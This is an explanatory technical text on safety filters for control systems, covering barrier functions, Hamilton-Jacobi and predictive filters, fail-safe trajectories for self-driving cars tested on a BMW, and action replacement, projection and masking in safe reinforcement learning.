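Leeman and colleagues explain that earlier predictive filters fixed the correction rule in advance, which often made them too cautious. Their filter, which handles linear systems, chooses the corrections together with the plan at every step. This enlarges the region where the filter can guarantee safety and reduces how often and how strongly it must intervene, but takes more computation. They also offer a more cautious version that does all the optimisation beforehand. The induction proof still holds with disturbances if the stored plan includes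 its corrections and the terminal set is robust control invariant.

### Control barrier functions

Some filters don't look for a plan at all. They use a *control barrier function* b(x), which is positive inside a chosen set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. One can think of b as the agent's remaining safety margin. In a simple discrete-time form, an action that leads from x to x' must satisfy

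b(x') − b(x) ≥ −γ b(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

The left side is the change in the margin over one step. The right side limits any loss to a fraction γ of the current margin. Rearranging gives b(x') ≥ (1 − γ) b(x), so a margin that starts at zero or above can never become negative. b is a valid barrier function only if every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the inequality.

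For the braking car on a dry road, the distance left over after full braking, d − v(v − 1)/2, is a valid barrier function. At distance 6 and speed 3 it equals 3, and the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | Margin afterwards | Accepted if γ = 1? | Accepted if γ = 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Hold speed | 0 | Yes | No |
| Accelerate | −4 | No | No |

With γ = 1, the inequality accepts exactly the safe actions. With γ = 1/2, the car must keep at least half its margin, so it may hold speed 3 only from distance 9, though distance 6 is safe. It may accelerate from speed 3 only from distance 17, though distance 10 is safe. The inequality restricts the driver well before the boundary, and the restriction tightens gradually as the margin shrinks.

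In continuous time, b's rate of change replaces the difference b(x') − b(x), and γ becomes a rate that can exceed 1. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (Bahati, Bena and Ames, 2025) explains that Nagumo's theorem requires only that b not decrease at the boundary. A barrier function extends this to the interior by limiting how fast b can decrease there, with a tighter limit as b approaches zero. If an unexpected disturbance pushes the system outside the set, b is negative and the same inequality requires it to increase, which brings the system back if the available actions are strong enough.

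Once an engineer has a barrier function, running the filter takes little computation. The filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies the inequality, checking only one step ahead. Finding a barrier function is much harder. For the braking car, distance to the wall is a natural candidate but not a valid one, because it is positive at distance 1 and speed 3, where the car hits the wall even under full braking. The squared-speed rule gives a valid function, d − v², but it excludes many safe states. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions generally give only an inner approximation of the maximal safe set and are difficult to construct for nonlinear systems.

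Limits on the available actions often cause trouble. Bahati and colleagues use a definition that allows actions of any size, so a function can satisfy the definition and still require harder braking than a real car can manage. An engineer has to check the inequality again with the real limits.

Bahati and colleagues build their functions from a map of the obstacles around a robot. They solve Poisson's equation, which also describes the height of a stretched membrane that is pinned down along the edge of every obstacle and gently pushed up from below. The height is zero at the obstacles and positive everywhere else. It is smoother than the distance to the nearest obstacle, which has a crease wherever two obstacles are equally close.

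The membrane depends only on the robot's surroundings, not its momentum, so its height alone identifies allowed positions rather than safe states. Bahati and colleagues therefore combined the membrane with the robot's dynamics to obtain a barrier function. They demonstrated the method on four-legged and humanoid robots as the obstacles around them changed.

### Intervening at the boundary, and intervening late

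A Hamilton-Jacobi filter uses the value V, the distance the agent can guarantee to keep from the unsafe set. The simplest form, which Borquez and colleagues call the *least restrictive* filter, allows every action while V is positive. When V reaches zero, it replaces the proposed action with the one that raises V fastest. The replacement is often an extreme action, such as the sharpest possible turn, so the controls can jump back and forth as the filter switches on and off. A gentler version replaces the proposed action with the closest one that stops V from falling.

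Borquez and colleagues recommend using V as a barrier function instead, with a large γ so that the filter intervenes only slightly before the boundary. They tried two values of γ on a small wheeled robot driving among obstacles at 0.3 metres per second. With γ = 0.5 the robot kept further from the obstacles than with γ = 2, but its controls were jerkier and used more energy.

A computer acts at intervals, so a filter that waits until V is zero may respond too late, as happened with the simulated blimp. For the wheeled robot, Borquez and colleagues set the filter to switch at V = 0.05 instead of 0, and the robot had no collisions.

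To prevent late switching, this threshold must be at least as large as the largest possible drop in V between two checks. That alone does not prove safety, because the safety controller also holds each action until the next check, and V may fall further in the meantime. Borquez and colleagues leave a full analysis to future work. They also suggest computing V for the discrete-time system, so that the filter can test the next state directly, as in the braking car example.

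Computing time causes a separate problem. Suppose the braking car is at distance 6 and speed 3, and its computer needs one step to check a proposal to hold speed. Meanwhile the car holds speed and moves to distance 3. The computer then approves holding speed, which was safe at distance 6 but now makes a crash unavoidable. The computer should predict where the car will be when the action takes effect and check the action from there.

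A stored plan also helps when computation is slow. If a check does not finish in time, the filter can treat it as failed and continue with the plan, and the induction proof still applies. However, a filter that often runs out of time will often override the agent.

Even with perfect timing, a filter that uses the slope of V can fail where V has no well-defined slope. Borquez and colleagues give the example of a car heading straight for the middle of an obstacle, where turning hard left and hard right are equally good. Their filter can use the slope from just one side, which amounts to choosing left or right. In their simulation, either choice got the car past the obstacle.

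### Learned safety values

A neural network can learn V when a system has too many state variables for a grid. Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach to do this for their six-variable rocket. The network takes a state and a time and estimates V, and training reduces how much the estimate violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Training took about two hours on one graphics processor. The rocket had to reach a landing pad rather than avoid an obstacle, but the same approach works for both tasks.

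A network that is accurate on average can still be dangerous if it is wrong about one important state. Suppose a network estimates V correctly for the braking car except at distance 5 and speed 4, where it gives 0 instead of −1. At distance 9 and speed 4, the filter would let the car hold speed, and the car would then be unable to stop.

If an engineer can prove that the estimate is never wrong by more than some amount e, the filter can accept only actions whose next state has an estimated value above e. That state's true value must then be positive, so these actions are safe. But the agent may later reach a safe state where no action passes this stricter test, so the engineer must also prove that at least one action always passes, or give the filter a stored plan to use when none does.

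Proving an error bound for every state is difficult. Borquez and colleagues checked their network by *scenario optimisation*, which draws random states and derives an error bound that holds with high confidence. This bound allows for a small share of states where the error is larger. An agent whose policy tends to lead it to those states may meet them far more often than they appeared in the random sample.

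In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) train one network to steer the system to a terminal set and another to produce disturbances that prevent this. The trained policy proposes a plan, and a separate optimisation calculates the worst outcome that any allowed disturbance could cause. The filter accepts the agent's action only if this outcome is acceptable. A badly trained policy makes the filter reject more actions, but it cannot make the filter accept an unsafe one.

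One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. The pendulum has only two state variables, so the maximal safe set could be computed on a grid for comparison. The set of states the filter verified was very close to this maximal set. A policy trained with the same amount of data to reach the terminal set as fast as possible gave a much smaller verified set, because the fastest route is often not the safest one.

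Li and colleagues also compared their filter with robust predictive control, which optimises the plan and the corrections together. Robust predictive control verified almost the entire maximal safe set, but took 5.2 seconds per check on average and 42 seconds at worst. Their own filter took 0.14 seconds on average and 0.26 at worst. But the pendulum's controller acts every 0.05 seconds, so a typical check would still last about three steps. On that computer, a filter that treated late checks as failures would hardly ever let the agent act.

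### Measuring how many safe actions a filter rejects

A filter can keep a car safe by leaving it parked, so engineers also need to measure how much the filter restricts the agent. Li and colleagues compare the verified states with the maximal safe set, which gives a clear answer but works only for small systems. Engineers can count the filter's interventions in any system, but the count includes necessary ones.

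Park and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee on restrictiveness for their filter. It searches for a plan by drawing N complete plans at random and simulating each one. If any of them is safe, the filter accepts the proposed action and stores the safest plan it found. If none is, it follows the plan already in storage. Their theorem says that if

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then whenever the filter intervenes, the chance that one more random plan would be safe is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. They use ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which requires 757 plans.

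The guarantee holds because a long run of unsafe plans is unlikely if safe plans are common. If more than 10% of the random plans were safe, the chance of drawing 350 unsafe ones in a row would be less than 10⁻¹⁶, so 757 draws are more than enough.

Even with this guarantee, the filter can needlessly reject more than 10% of safe actions. Suppose the only safe route leads through a narrow gap and one random plan in 1,000 finds it. A filter that tries 757 plans will miss the gap 47% of the time, and will needlessly reject a safe action each time it does. The theorem still holds, because one in 1,000 is well below 10%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on how the filter draws its plans and is not an absolute measure of restrictiveness.

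How the filter draws plans therefore matters a great deal. Older sampling filters draw them from a single bell-shaped distribution, which tends to settle on one way around an obstacle. Park and colleagues start with 12 trial plans and move them towards safer ones while pushing them apart, so some may pass on the left and others on the right. The filter then draws its random plans near these 12.

They compared the two methods on a simulated robot among round obstacles. With the older method, the robot got stuck, while with the new one it reached its goal. They then placed the robot at every point of a fine grid, at full speed and with a fixed heading, and counted the points where each filter intervened:

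| Plans drawn | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| 379 | 4,717 | 5,794 |
| 757 | 4,672 | 5,730 |
| 7,569 | 4,549 | 5,601 |

With 757 plans, the new method intervened at 18% fewer points. Drawing ten times as many plans reduced its interventions by less than 3%, so in this test changing how plans were drawn helped far more than drawing more of them.

The table does not show how many interventions were needless, because no safe continuation exists at some of the points. To test their theorem, Park and colleagues drew another 100,000 plans at every point where a filter had intervened. When the filter used the new method with 757 plans, at most 0.39% of the 100,000 test plans were safe at any one point, far below the limit of 10%. But the share was above zero at one or more points, so the filter had rejected at least one safe action.

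A second experiment gives a more direct estimate. Park and colleagues simulated a crossing without traffic lights, where a learned controller set the acceleration of three, four or five vehicles. In 100 test cases for each number of vehicles, the controller alone caused 4, 12 and 15 collisions. With the filter there were no collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases.

The filter must have intervened in every run that would otherwise have ended in a collision. It also rejected actions in some runs that the controller alone would have completed without a collision. This happened in 4 of 96 such runs with three vehicles, 9 of 88 with four, and 23 of 85 with five.

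## Safe actions for self-driving vehicles

The braking car could use standing still as its terminal set because the wall never moves. But a real car shares the road with people whose plans it does not know, so a spot where it could safely stop now may be in someone's path three seconds later.

Road tests alone can hardly show that a self-driving car is safe. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, cites an estimate that test cars would have to drive about 8 billion kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. A thousand cars driving day and night at 75 km/h would take about 12 years to cover that distance. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich, working with BMW, developed a way for the car to check each planned movement just before carrying it out.

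### Invariably safe sets

In 2018, Pek and Althoff recursively defined a vehicle's state as safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. The *invariably safe set* at time t contains the states that are collision-free at t and from which the car can avoid collisions at every later time. The set depends on t because other road users move, so a gap in the next lane that is in the set now may have closed two seconds later.

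Pek and Althoff start their recursion with a car standing still behind another stopped vehicle. They base this choice on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty on driving rules. The car can stay safe by keeping its speed at zero, and anyone who drives into it has broken the rules.

From there they work backwards in short intervals of time. The first step finds the states from which the car can reach that standstill within one interval without a collision. The next step finds the states from which it can reach the first group, and so on:

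S(k) = states from which the car can reach S(k − 1) within one interval without a collision.

By induction, the vehicle can come to a standstill without a collision from every state in these sets. Unlike the deletion procedure, this calculation starts with safe states and adds more, so stopping it early leaves out some safe states but never includes unsafe ones.

### Room to brake or room to swerve

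The full backward calculation is too slow for a moving car in most traffic, so Pek and Althoff approximate the invariably safe set from inside, using two groups of states that are quick to compute.

In the first group, the car is far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid it by braking. The *safe distance* is

v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + vδ,

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration and δ its reaction time, while u and b are the speed and hardest possible braking of the vehicle in front. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is that of the vehicle in front, and the third is how far the car travels before its brakes act.

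In one of Pek and Althoff's simulations, a car drives along a motorway at 20 m/s when another vehicle cuts in at 13.5 m/s. Both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. The safe distance is

400/16 − 182.25/16 + 20 × 0.3 = 25 − 11.4 + 6 = 19.6 metres.

If the vehicle in front could brake at 10 m/s², the distance would be 21.9 metres. An engineer who underestimates how hard others can brake therefore lets the car follow too closely.

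The formula compares where the two vehicles stop. That is enough if the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car behind. If it can't, the two may collide while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry at 18 m/s that can brake only at 4 m/s². The formula gives a required gap of zero because the lorry would stop much further on, yet the gap shrinks by about 2.1 metres before the car is slower than the lorry. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, a later paper by Pek and Althoff, includes a second formula for this case.

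In the second group of states, the car can avoid the vehicle in front by changing lanes. On a straight road, moving sideways by a distance w takes

√(2w/c) + steering reaction time,

where c is the greatest sideways acceleration. The *evasive distance* is how far the car travels in that time minus how far the vehicle in front travels while braking as hard as it can. In the motorway example, w is 3.75 metres, c is 8 m/s² and the steering reaction time is 0.1 seconds, so the lane change takes 1.07 seconds. The car covers 21.4 metres and the other vehicle 9.9, which makes the evasive distance 11.5 metres. The car must also end up at a safe distance from the vehicles in its new lane.

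The two vehicles were each 3 metres long and their centres were 15 metres apart, leaving a 12-metre gap. That was too short for the car to brake in time, but just long enough for it to swerve. When Pek and Althoff blocked the left lane with a stationary obstacle, the car could avoid a collision only by using the hard shoulder, so the state was safe only if the car was allowed to drive there.

They also calculated the car's *time-to-react*, the longest it can continue on its present trajectory while an evasive trajectory is still guaranteed to exist. Formally, it is the latest time at which the trajectory is in the invariably safe set. In the motorway example it was 0.15 seconds. An older measure, time-to-collision, gives the time until impact, but the last chance to prevent the impact may come much earlier. A program that uses an inner approximation may calculate a time-to-react that is slightly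 too early, because it misses some evasive trajectories.

Pek and Althoff's approximation leaves out states from which the car can escape only by braking and steering together. It accounts for bends, where the tyres use part of their grip to hold the curve. A car taking a bend at 80% of its maximum speed for that bend has about 77% of its braking left. The program also places imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the sensors' view, so the car can always stop within the visible stretch of road.

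The program divides each lane into sections between neighbouring vehicles and does a fixed number of calculations for each section. Computing time therefore grows in proportion to the number of road users, excluding the time needed to predict their movements.

### How much the approximation misses

Pek and Althoff tested the approximation in simulation. In one city scenario, a car had to overtake a slower vehicle and fit in behind another one. They planned two manoeuvres, each 3.5 seconds long and free of collisions. The first ended at 10.3 m/s, and the second ended at 11.1 m/s and 2.7 metres further along. Only the first ended in the approximated set. A state outside an inner approximation may still be safe, so they continued the simulation beyond 3.5 seconds. After the second manoeuvre, the car could not stop without hitting the vehicle ahead.

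Computing the set and checking a final state took less than 0.3 milliseconds on a 1.4 GHz processor. Pek and Althoff compared this set with an outer approximation, which took about one second to compute for each position sampled along the road. The true boundary lies between the two approximations, which were never more than 3.1 metres apart. Pek and Althoff call this gap tight because it is less than a typical car length, although the simulated vehicles were only 3 metres long. The comparison covers only this scenario.

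In a third simulation, a car approaching a T-junction had two seconds before it decided whether to go straight on or turn right. Pek and Althoff computed a safe set for each route and required the car to be in both sets at the moment of decision. The intersection of two control invariant sets may not be control invariant, but here it doesn't need to be, because the car has to be in the intersection only at that moment and afterwards stays in the set for its chosen route.

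### Predicting everything others may lawfully do

All these calculations depend on where other road users could be. Many planners predict only the most likely movements, so the car may crash when another road user does something less likely. If a planner instead allowed for every physically possible movement, Koschi points out, the car could not even pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle could swerve into the car's lane at any time.

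*Set-based prediction* computes every position a road user could physically reach, then removes those it could reach only by breaking certain traffic rules. For vehicles, this rules out reversing, leaving the road, moving into a lane meant for oncoming traffic and cutting in too close in front of the self-driving car. Pedestrians may use crossings. Those walking towards the road may continue across it at roughly a right angle, and those walking alongside it may step a little way into it.

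The prediction starts from all positions and speeds consistent with the sensor readings, which accounts for measurement errors. Koschi also adds phantom road users wherever someone could be hidden from view.

If the programmer leaves out a traffic rule, the predicted region is larger than necessary and the car becomes more cautious. Stating a rule too strictly is dangerous because it removes legal movements from the prediction.

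The assumed physical limits matter just as much. For the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, which a running child easily exceeds. They also assumed that other vehicles brake at no more than 5 m/s², although their 2018 simulations had used 8 and 10 m/s². If two cars are driving at 12.5 m/s and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is 7.7 metres when the front car brakes at 5 m/s², but 13.5 metres when it brakes at 8 m/s².

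### Fail-safe trajectories

The Munich researchers put their check between the program that plans the car's route through traffic and the program that operates the steering and brakes. The planner proposes an *intended trajectory*, usually based on what others will most likely do. The check then looks for two things:

1. a first part of the intended trajectory that avoids every place where another road user could be;
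2. a *fail-safe trajectory* that continues from the end of this part, avoids the same places and ends in an invariably safe set, for example with the car stationary in a permitted spot.

The car starts the intended trajectory only if the check finds both in time. Otherwise it continues with the last trajectory that passed, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end if necessary. The proof that this keeps the car safe uses the same induction as for stored plans, and assumes that other road users behave lawfully.

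Finding a fail-safe trajectory quickly is difficult because a car's steering and speed affect each other. Pek and Althoff plan the motion along the road first and the sideways motion second, which gives two optimisation problems that standard solvers handle quickly. The program first checks whether braking alone is enough. If not, it calculates the sideways acceleration needed to swerve and limits braking to the remaining grip. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve needs 4.8 m/s², up to 6.4 m/s² remains for braking, because 4.8² + 6.4² = 8². This method can fail to find a manoeuvre that requires closely coordinated braking and steering, in which case the car falls back on its previous fail-safe trajectory.

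In the BMW tests, the fail-safe trajectory began at the time-to-react, so the check took over as late as it safely could.

### Tests on recorded traffic

In 2020, Koschi, Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger and Matthias Althoff tested the method on city traffic they had recorded from a BMW 7 Series. They ran the check afterwards on a computer, and each run took 177 milliseconds on average. The simulated car received a new intended trajectory every 0.6 seconds.

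In one scenario, the car had to turn left across a lane with oncoming vehicles and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the planner's proposals failed the check, because the car might have had to stop in the path of an oncoming vehicle to wait for a cyclist. The fail-safe trajectory stopped the car before the junction. Once the cyclist had gone by, the turn passed the check, and the car completed it ahead of the oncoming traffic.

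In another scenario, a man looking at his phone stepped into the road. The researchers had switched off the rule against jaywalking for this pedestrian, so the prediction already included his crossing. The next three intended trajectories failed the check, and the car slowed on its first fail-safe trajectory and let him cross. This shows that the car can handle a jaywalker when its prediction allows for jaywalking, but it doesn't test whether the car can recognise which pedestrians are likely to jaywalk.

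The researchers repeated both scenarios with a planner that ignored all other road users, to imitate a program that has not yet learned to avoid collisions. The car still had no collisions. At the junction, it braked at up to 6 m/s² and then stood still for less than two seconds. With the jaywalker, it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than its 6.09 m/s with a sensible planner. However, the road users in these tests were recordings, so they could not react to the car.

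### Drives with a BMW test vehicle

Pek and Althoff also ran the check on board a BMW 7 Series in 127 driving experiments. They report that the car stayed safe in all of them and describe three in detail:

| Scenario | Response | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Foam dummy of a car in the lane | Braked to a stop just in front of it | 13 ms |
| Simulated vehicle cuts in and brakes hard | Swerved onto the hard shoulder | 26 ms |
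| Foam pedestrian with simulated movement | Swerved into the left lane, then stopped | 23 ms |

The foam car test used a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle, until the fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds. In the pedestrian test, the simulated step into the road was timed to coincide with the time-to-react, to force the car to swerve. The swerve produced the strongest sideways acceleration of all the experiments, 4.8 m/s².

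The experiments show that a real car can follow these trajectories and that an on-board computer can calculate them in time. They provide less evidence about the predictions, since the researchers controlled how the simulated vehicle and pedestrian moved.

In a separate study, Pek and Althoff tested how often the check would interfere in ordinary traffic. On 13 March 2019, a human driver took the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route between Unterschleißheim and Munich. Pek and Althoff treated the driver's inputs as the intended trajectory and ran the check on the data afterwards. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed. If that drive lasted the average 23 minutes, the failures add up to about 23 seconds.

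They then examined each failure by hand:

| Cause | Failed checks | Classified as justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction did not know who had right of way | 33 | No |
| Solver missed an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | No |
| Vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

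The 18 cases of high uncertainty are open to dispute because some of these situations may have been harmless, although refusing approval was correct given the information available. Most of the 54 unjustified failures came from missing right-of-way rules, which programmers can add. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

Passengers may not mind such interventions. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports user studies of an adaptive cruise control, which suggest that people feel safer and more comfortable with the check than without it.

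### The objection that nowhere stays free

Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, doubts that a robot can guarantee safety by considering everything that others might do, because the region a moving person could occupy keeps growing. Someone who walks at up to 2 m/s could be anywhere within 10 metres after five seconds and within 120 metres after a minute. Eventually the region covers all of the robot's surroundings, so every trajectory leads into it and every state counts as an inevitable collision state. In an article on self-driving vehicles, Fraichard applies the same argument to roads. He writes that using probabilities avoids the problem, but only lets a vehicle minimise the risk of a collision, not rule one out.

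His motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He proposes *passive motion safety*, which guarantees that the vehicle will be at rest if a collision happens. If everyone on the road met this guarantee, nobody would collide. Koschi objects that it suits mobile robots better than road traffic, because a car could satisfy it by stopping where others can't avoid hitting the car.

The Munich researchers instead aim for *legal safety*, which requires the car to avoid collisions as long as others behave lawfully. The predicted regions then grow more slowly because, for example, an oncoming driver has to stay on his side of the road. The predictions also need to extend only until the car has stopped, and in the BMW tests the fail-safe trajectories lasted five seconds. Each new check starts from fresh measurements, so the regions shrink back before they can fill the road.

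Once the car has stopped, its safety depends entirely on the legal rule that others must not drive into a stationary vehicle. Without that rule, Fraichard's argument would apply again, because the predicted regions would eventually reach the car.

### When people break the rules

People often break traffic rules. In the Munich study, the most common justified reason for a failed check was that the test driver himself was following too closely. When others break the rules, legal safety may only establish who was to blame.

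The method allows for some rule-breaking. In the BMW tests, the prediction allowed for vehicles exceeding the speed limit by 20%. Koschi's prediction method also monitors other road users and, when one breaks a rule, drops the assumption that this person will obey it. If a driver crosses into the wrong lane, for example, the car looks for a new fail-safe trajectory that accounts for this. But the induction proof no longer applies at that point, so one may not exist.

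A designer can reduce this danger by identifying where the car becomes committed to a manoeuvre. Suppose the manoeuvre crosses an area where the car must not stop, such as an oncoming lane. The *point of no return* is the last point from which the car can still stop before the area. The *point of guaranteed arrival* is the first point from which it is certain to get through before anyone else could arrive. If the car reaches the point of guaranteed arrival no later than the point of no return, it can always either stop before the area or get through safely. Otherwise, it passes through a stretch where it can no longer stop in time and has to rely on others to let it through.

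Suppose a car is about to turn left across an oncoming lane at 8 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², it needs 10.4 metres to stop, so its point of no return is 10.4 metres before the lane. To clear the lane, it must travel another 12 metres past the lane's edge. Covering all 22.4 metres at constant speed takes 2.8 seconds. An oncoming vehicle 45 metres from the crossing point would arrive after 3.2 seconds at the speed limit of 13.9 m/s, so the turning car would clear the lane first. If the oncoming vehicle were travelling 20% above the limit, it would arrive after 2.7 seconds, so the turning car should wait.

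The designer can therefore make more pessimistic assumptions before the point of no return than elsewhere, although the car will then wait somewhat longer at junctions. This protects the car only from the violations the designer has allowed for. A vehicle at twice the speed limit would cover the 45 metres in 1.6 seconds, and a car that had started to turn assuming 20% speeding might be unable to avoid it.

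### The view from 2020 on certification

The 2020 study named certification as the main obstacle to commercial use. It found only limited regulation at the time of how autonomous vehicles plan their movements, and it offered legal safety as a standard that authorities could adopt. Pek and Althoff likewise wrote that authorities would have to regulate the safety of autonomous vehicles before manufacturers could have the method certified for production cars.

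A certificate for this method would cover only accidents caused by wrong decisions. Fraichard distinguishes these from accidents caused by faulty hardware or software and by errors of perception. He cites a crash in May 2016 that killed the driver of a self-driving vehicle after its camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. A fail-safe trajectory would not have helped, because it is planned to avoid only the obstacles that the sensors report. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

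## Restricting a learning agent to safe actions

The Munich check kept a simulated car from colliding even when its planner ignored all other road users, so a similar check could supervise a planner that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns an action's value largely by trying it, and at first it tries actions more or less at random. If the braking car is at distance 6 and speed 3, accelerating makes a crash unavoidable, and a random choice among its three actions has a one-in-three chance of being acceleration. The crash comes one step later, whatever the car does in between, so the program may attribute it to the wrong action. It usually needs many crashes to identify which action caused them.

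In a simulator, these crashes waste only computing time, but Walter and colleagues still see a reason to filter the agent's actions during training. An agent trained without the filter may come to rely on actions that the filter later forbids, and may never have learned a safe alternative.

Krasowski and colleagues call a method *provably safe reinforcement learning* if the agent executes only actions verified as safe, during training and afterwards. Their literature search found 47 works of this kind. Computer scientists often use the term *shield* for the filter that restricts the agent to safe actions. In an early version from 2018, the agent submitted a ranked list of actions and the shield executed the highest-ranked safe one. If no action on the list was safe, the shield picked a safe action at random. The designers derived the shield from rules in temporal logic, a method that is practical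 only for small, finite sets of states.

### Replacement, projection and masking

In the earlier example of the ball on the hill, the ball's distance from the top doubles every second, the agent can push it by up to 1 metre either way, and it is safe within 1 metre of the top. At 0.4 metres, a push of a takes it to 0.8 + a, so the safe pushes run from −1 to 0.2 metres. Suppose a checker can verify all of them.

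With *action replacement*, the filter executes a verified action instead of any proposal that fails the check. The substitute may come from a backup controller, which here might push by −0.8 to return the ball to the top, or the filter may draw it at random from the verified actions. With *action projection*, the filter executes the verified action closest to the proposal. With *action masking*, the agent can choose only among verified actions. For an interval, this can be done by rescaling the full range of pushes to the safe range, which here means executing 0.6a − 0.4.

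| Agent's output | Backup replacement | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.8 | Anything from −1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | Anything from −1 to 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.22 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

Projection changes an unsafe proposal as little as possible, but it can leave the agent with few safe actions at the next step. The projected push of 0.2 takes the ball to exactly 1 metre, where the only safe action is a full push back. The backup push takes the ball to the top, where every push is safe.

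Masking is simpler when the agent chooses from a list of actions. Suppose the braking car is at distance 6 and speed 3, and its policy gives braking a probability of 20%, holding speed 30% and accelerating 50%. The mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero and scales up the other two in proportion, to 40% for braking and 60% for holding speed.

The three methods also need different information. Replacement needs only one verified action, whereas masking needs a large part of the verified set so that the agent has enough actions to choose from. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are a list of manoeuvres.

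### What the agent learns from a changed action

Suppose the agent proposes a push of 0.8, but the backup controller applies a push of −0.8 instead, and the ball earns a high reward for reaching the top. The learning program must credit the reward to one of the two pushes.

If the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, it treats the filter as part of the environment. It learns that proposing a push of 0.8 at this position brings the ball to the top. The agent can learn a good policy this way, but proposing −0.8 earns the same reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to stop proposing 0.8, and it may always need the filter.

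If the program attributes the outcome to the executed push, its records describe the physics correctly. *Off-policy* algorithms can use these records because they can learn from actions another controller chose. *On-policy* algorithms need data from the agent's current policy, which might rarely choose a push of −0.8.

A penalty for triggering the filter gives the agent a reason to propose safe actions itself. This penalty is easier to set than the penalty for failure that Massiani and colleagues studied, because the filter prevents the failure whatever the size of the penalty. But it can still distort the task, because the agent may learn to stay far from the boundary even when the best route runs close to it.

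The filter also changes which actions the agent tries. If the agent proposes pushes spread evenly between −1 and 1, 40% of them are above 0.2. Projection changes all of these to 0.2, so 40% of the agent's experience comes from a single action. Backup replacement changes them all to −0.8, with the same effect. Random replacement spreads this 40% evenly over the safe range, which increases exploration but makes the agent's behaviour less like its own policy.

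Some algorithms also differentiate through a simulator to find out how a small change in the action would change the reward. With a filter in between, the chain rule gives

d(reward)/d(proposal) = d(reward)/d(executed action) × d(executed action)/d(proposal).

Under projection, the last factor is 1 for a safe proposal. For a proposal of 0.8 it is 0, because proposing 0.79 would still lead to a push of 0.2, so the agent gets no signal about which way to change. Under the mask in the table the factor is always 0.6, so the mask weakens the signal but never removes it. With several controls, projection removes only the part of the signal that points straight out of the safe set.

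### Two early driving agents

Krasowski and colleagues list two of their group's earlier driving agents as examples of masking. The 2020 agent learned to change lanes, and its mask was based on set-based prediction of where other vehicles could be. The 2022 agent learned to drive in cities, and its mask was based on the part of the invariably safe set in which the car can avoid a collision by braking. Both agents chose from a short list of actions and learned in simulators.

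Krasowski's check for intersections prevented collisions there, but the cars reached their destinations less often. More training could not have taught the agent to cross sooner, because the mask kept it from trying.

### The first benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three methods on the same tasks. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor steady while it moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. They used five learning setups: the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN, and the on-policy algorithm PPO with either continuous or discrete actions. They trained each combination ten times, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. All three methods used the same robust control invariant set, so the comparison did not depend on how well each method found safe states.

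No filtered agent violated the safety constraints. In quadrotor test flights without a filter, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96%. Discrete PPO had no violations in those flights, but unfiltered agents in general kept violating the constraints during training, even after their performance levelled off.

Random replacement earned the highest average reward over the five setups, but results varied, as these quadrotor scores show. Scores closer to zero are better, and in each case the learning program credited the action the agent proposed.

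| Learning setup | No filter | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Each of the three methods performs best in one row. With PPO, the standard deviation reached 0.16, as large as many of the gaps between methods.

The choice of credited action sometimes mattered more than the choice of filter. When discrete PPO with random replacement credited the executed action instead of the proposed one, its score fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened in 82% of steps, up from 2%. SAC, which is off-policy, scored −0.15 either way.

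Penalizing the agent for triggering the filter gave the best results on average for both replacement and projection. With discrete PPO and a backup controller, the penalty cut interventions from 41% of steps to 1% and improved the score from −0.34 to −0.19. With continuous PPO and the same filter, it also reduced interventions, but the score fell from −0.27 to −0.31.

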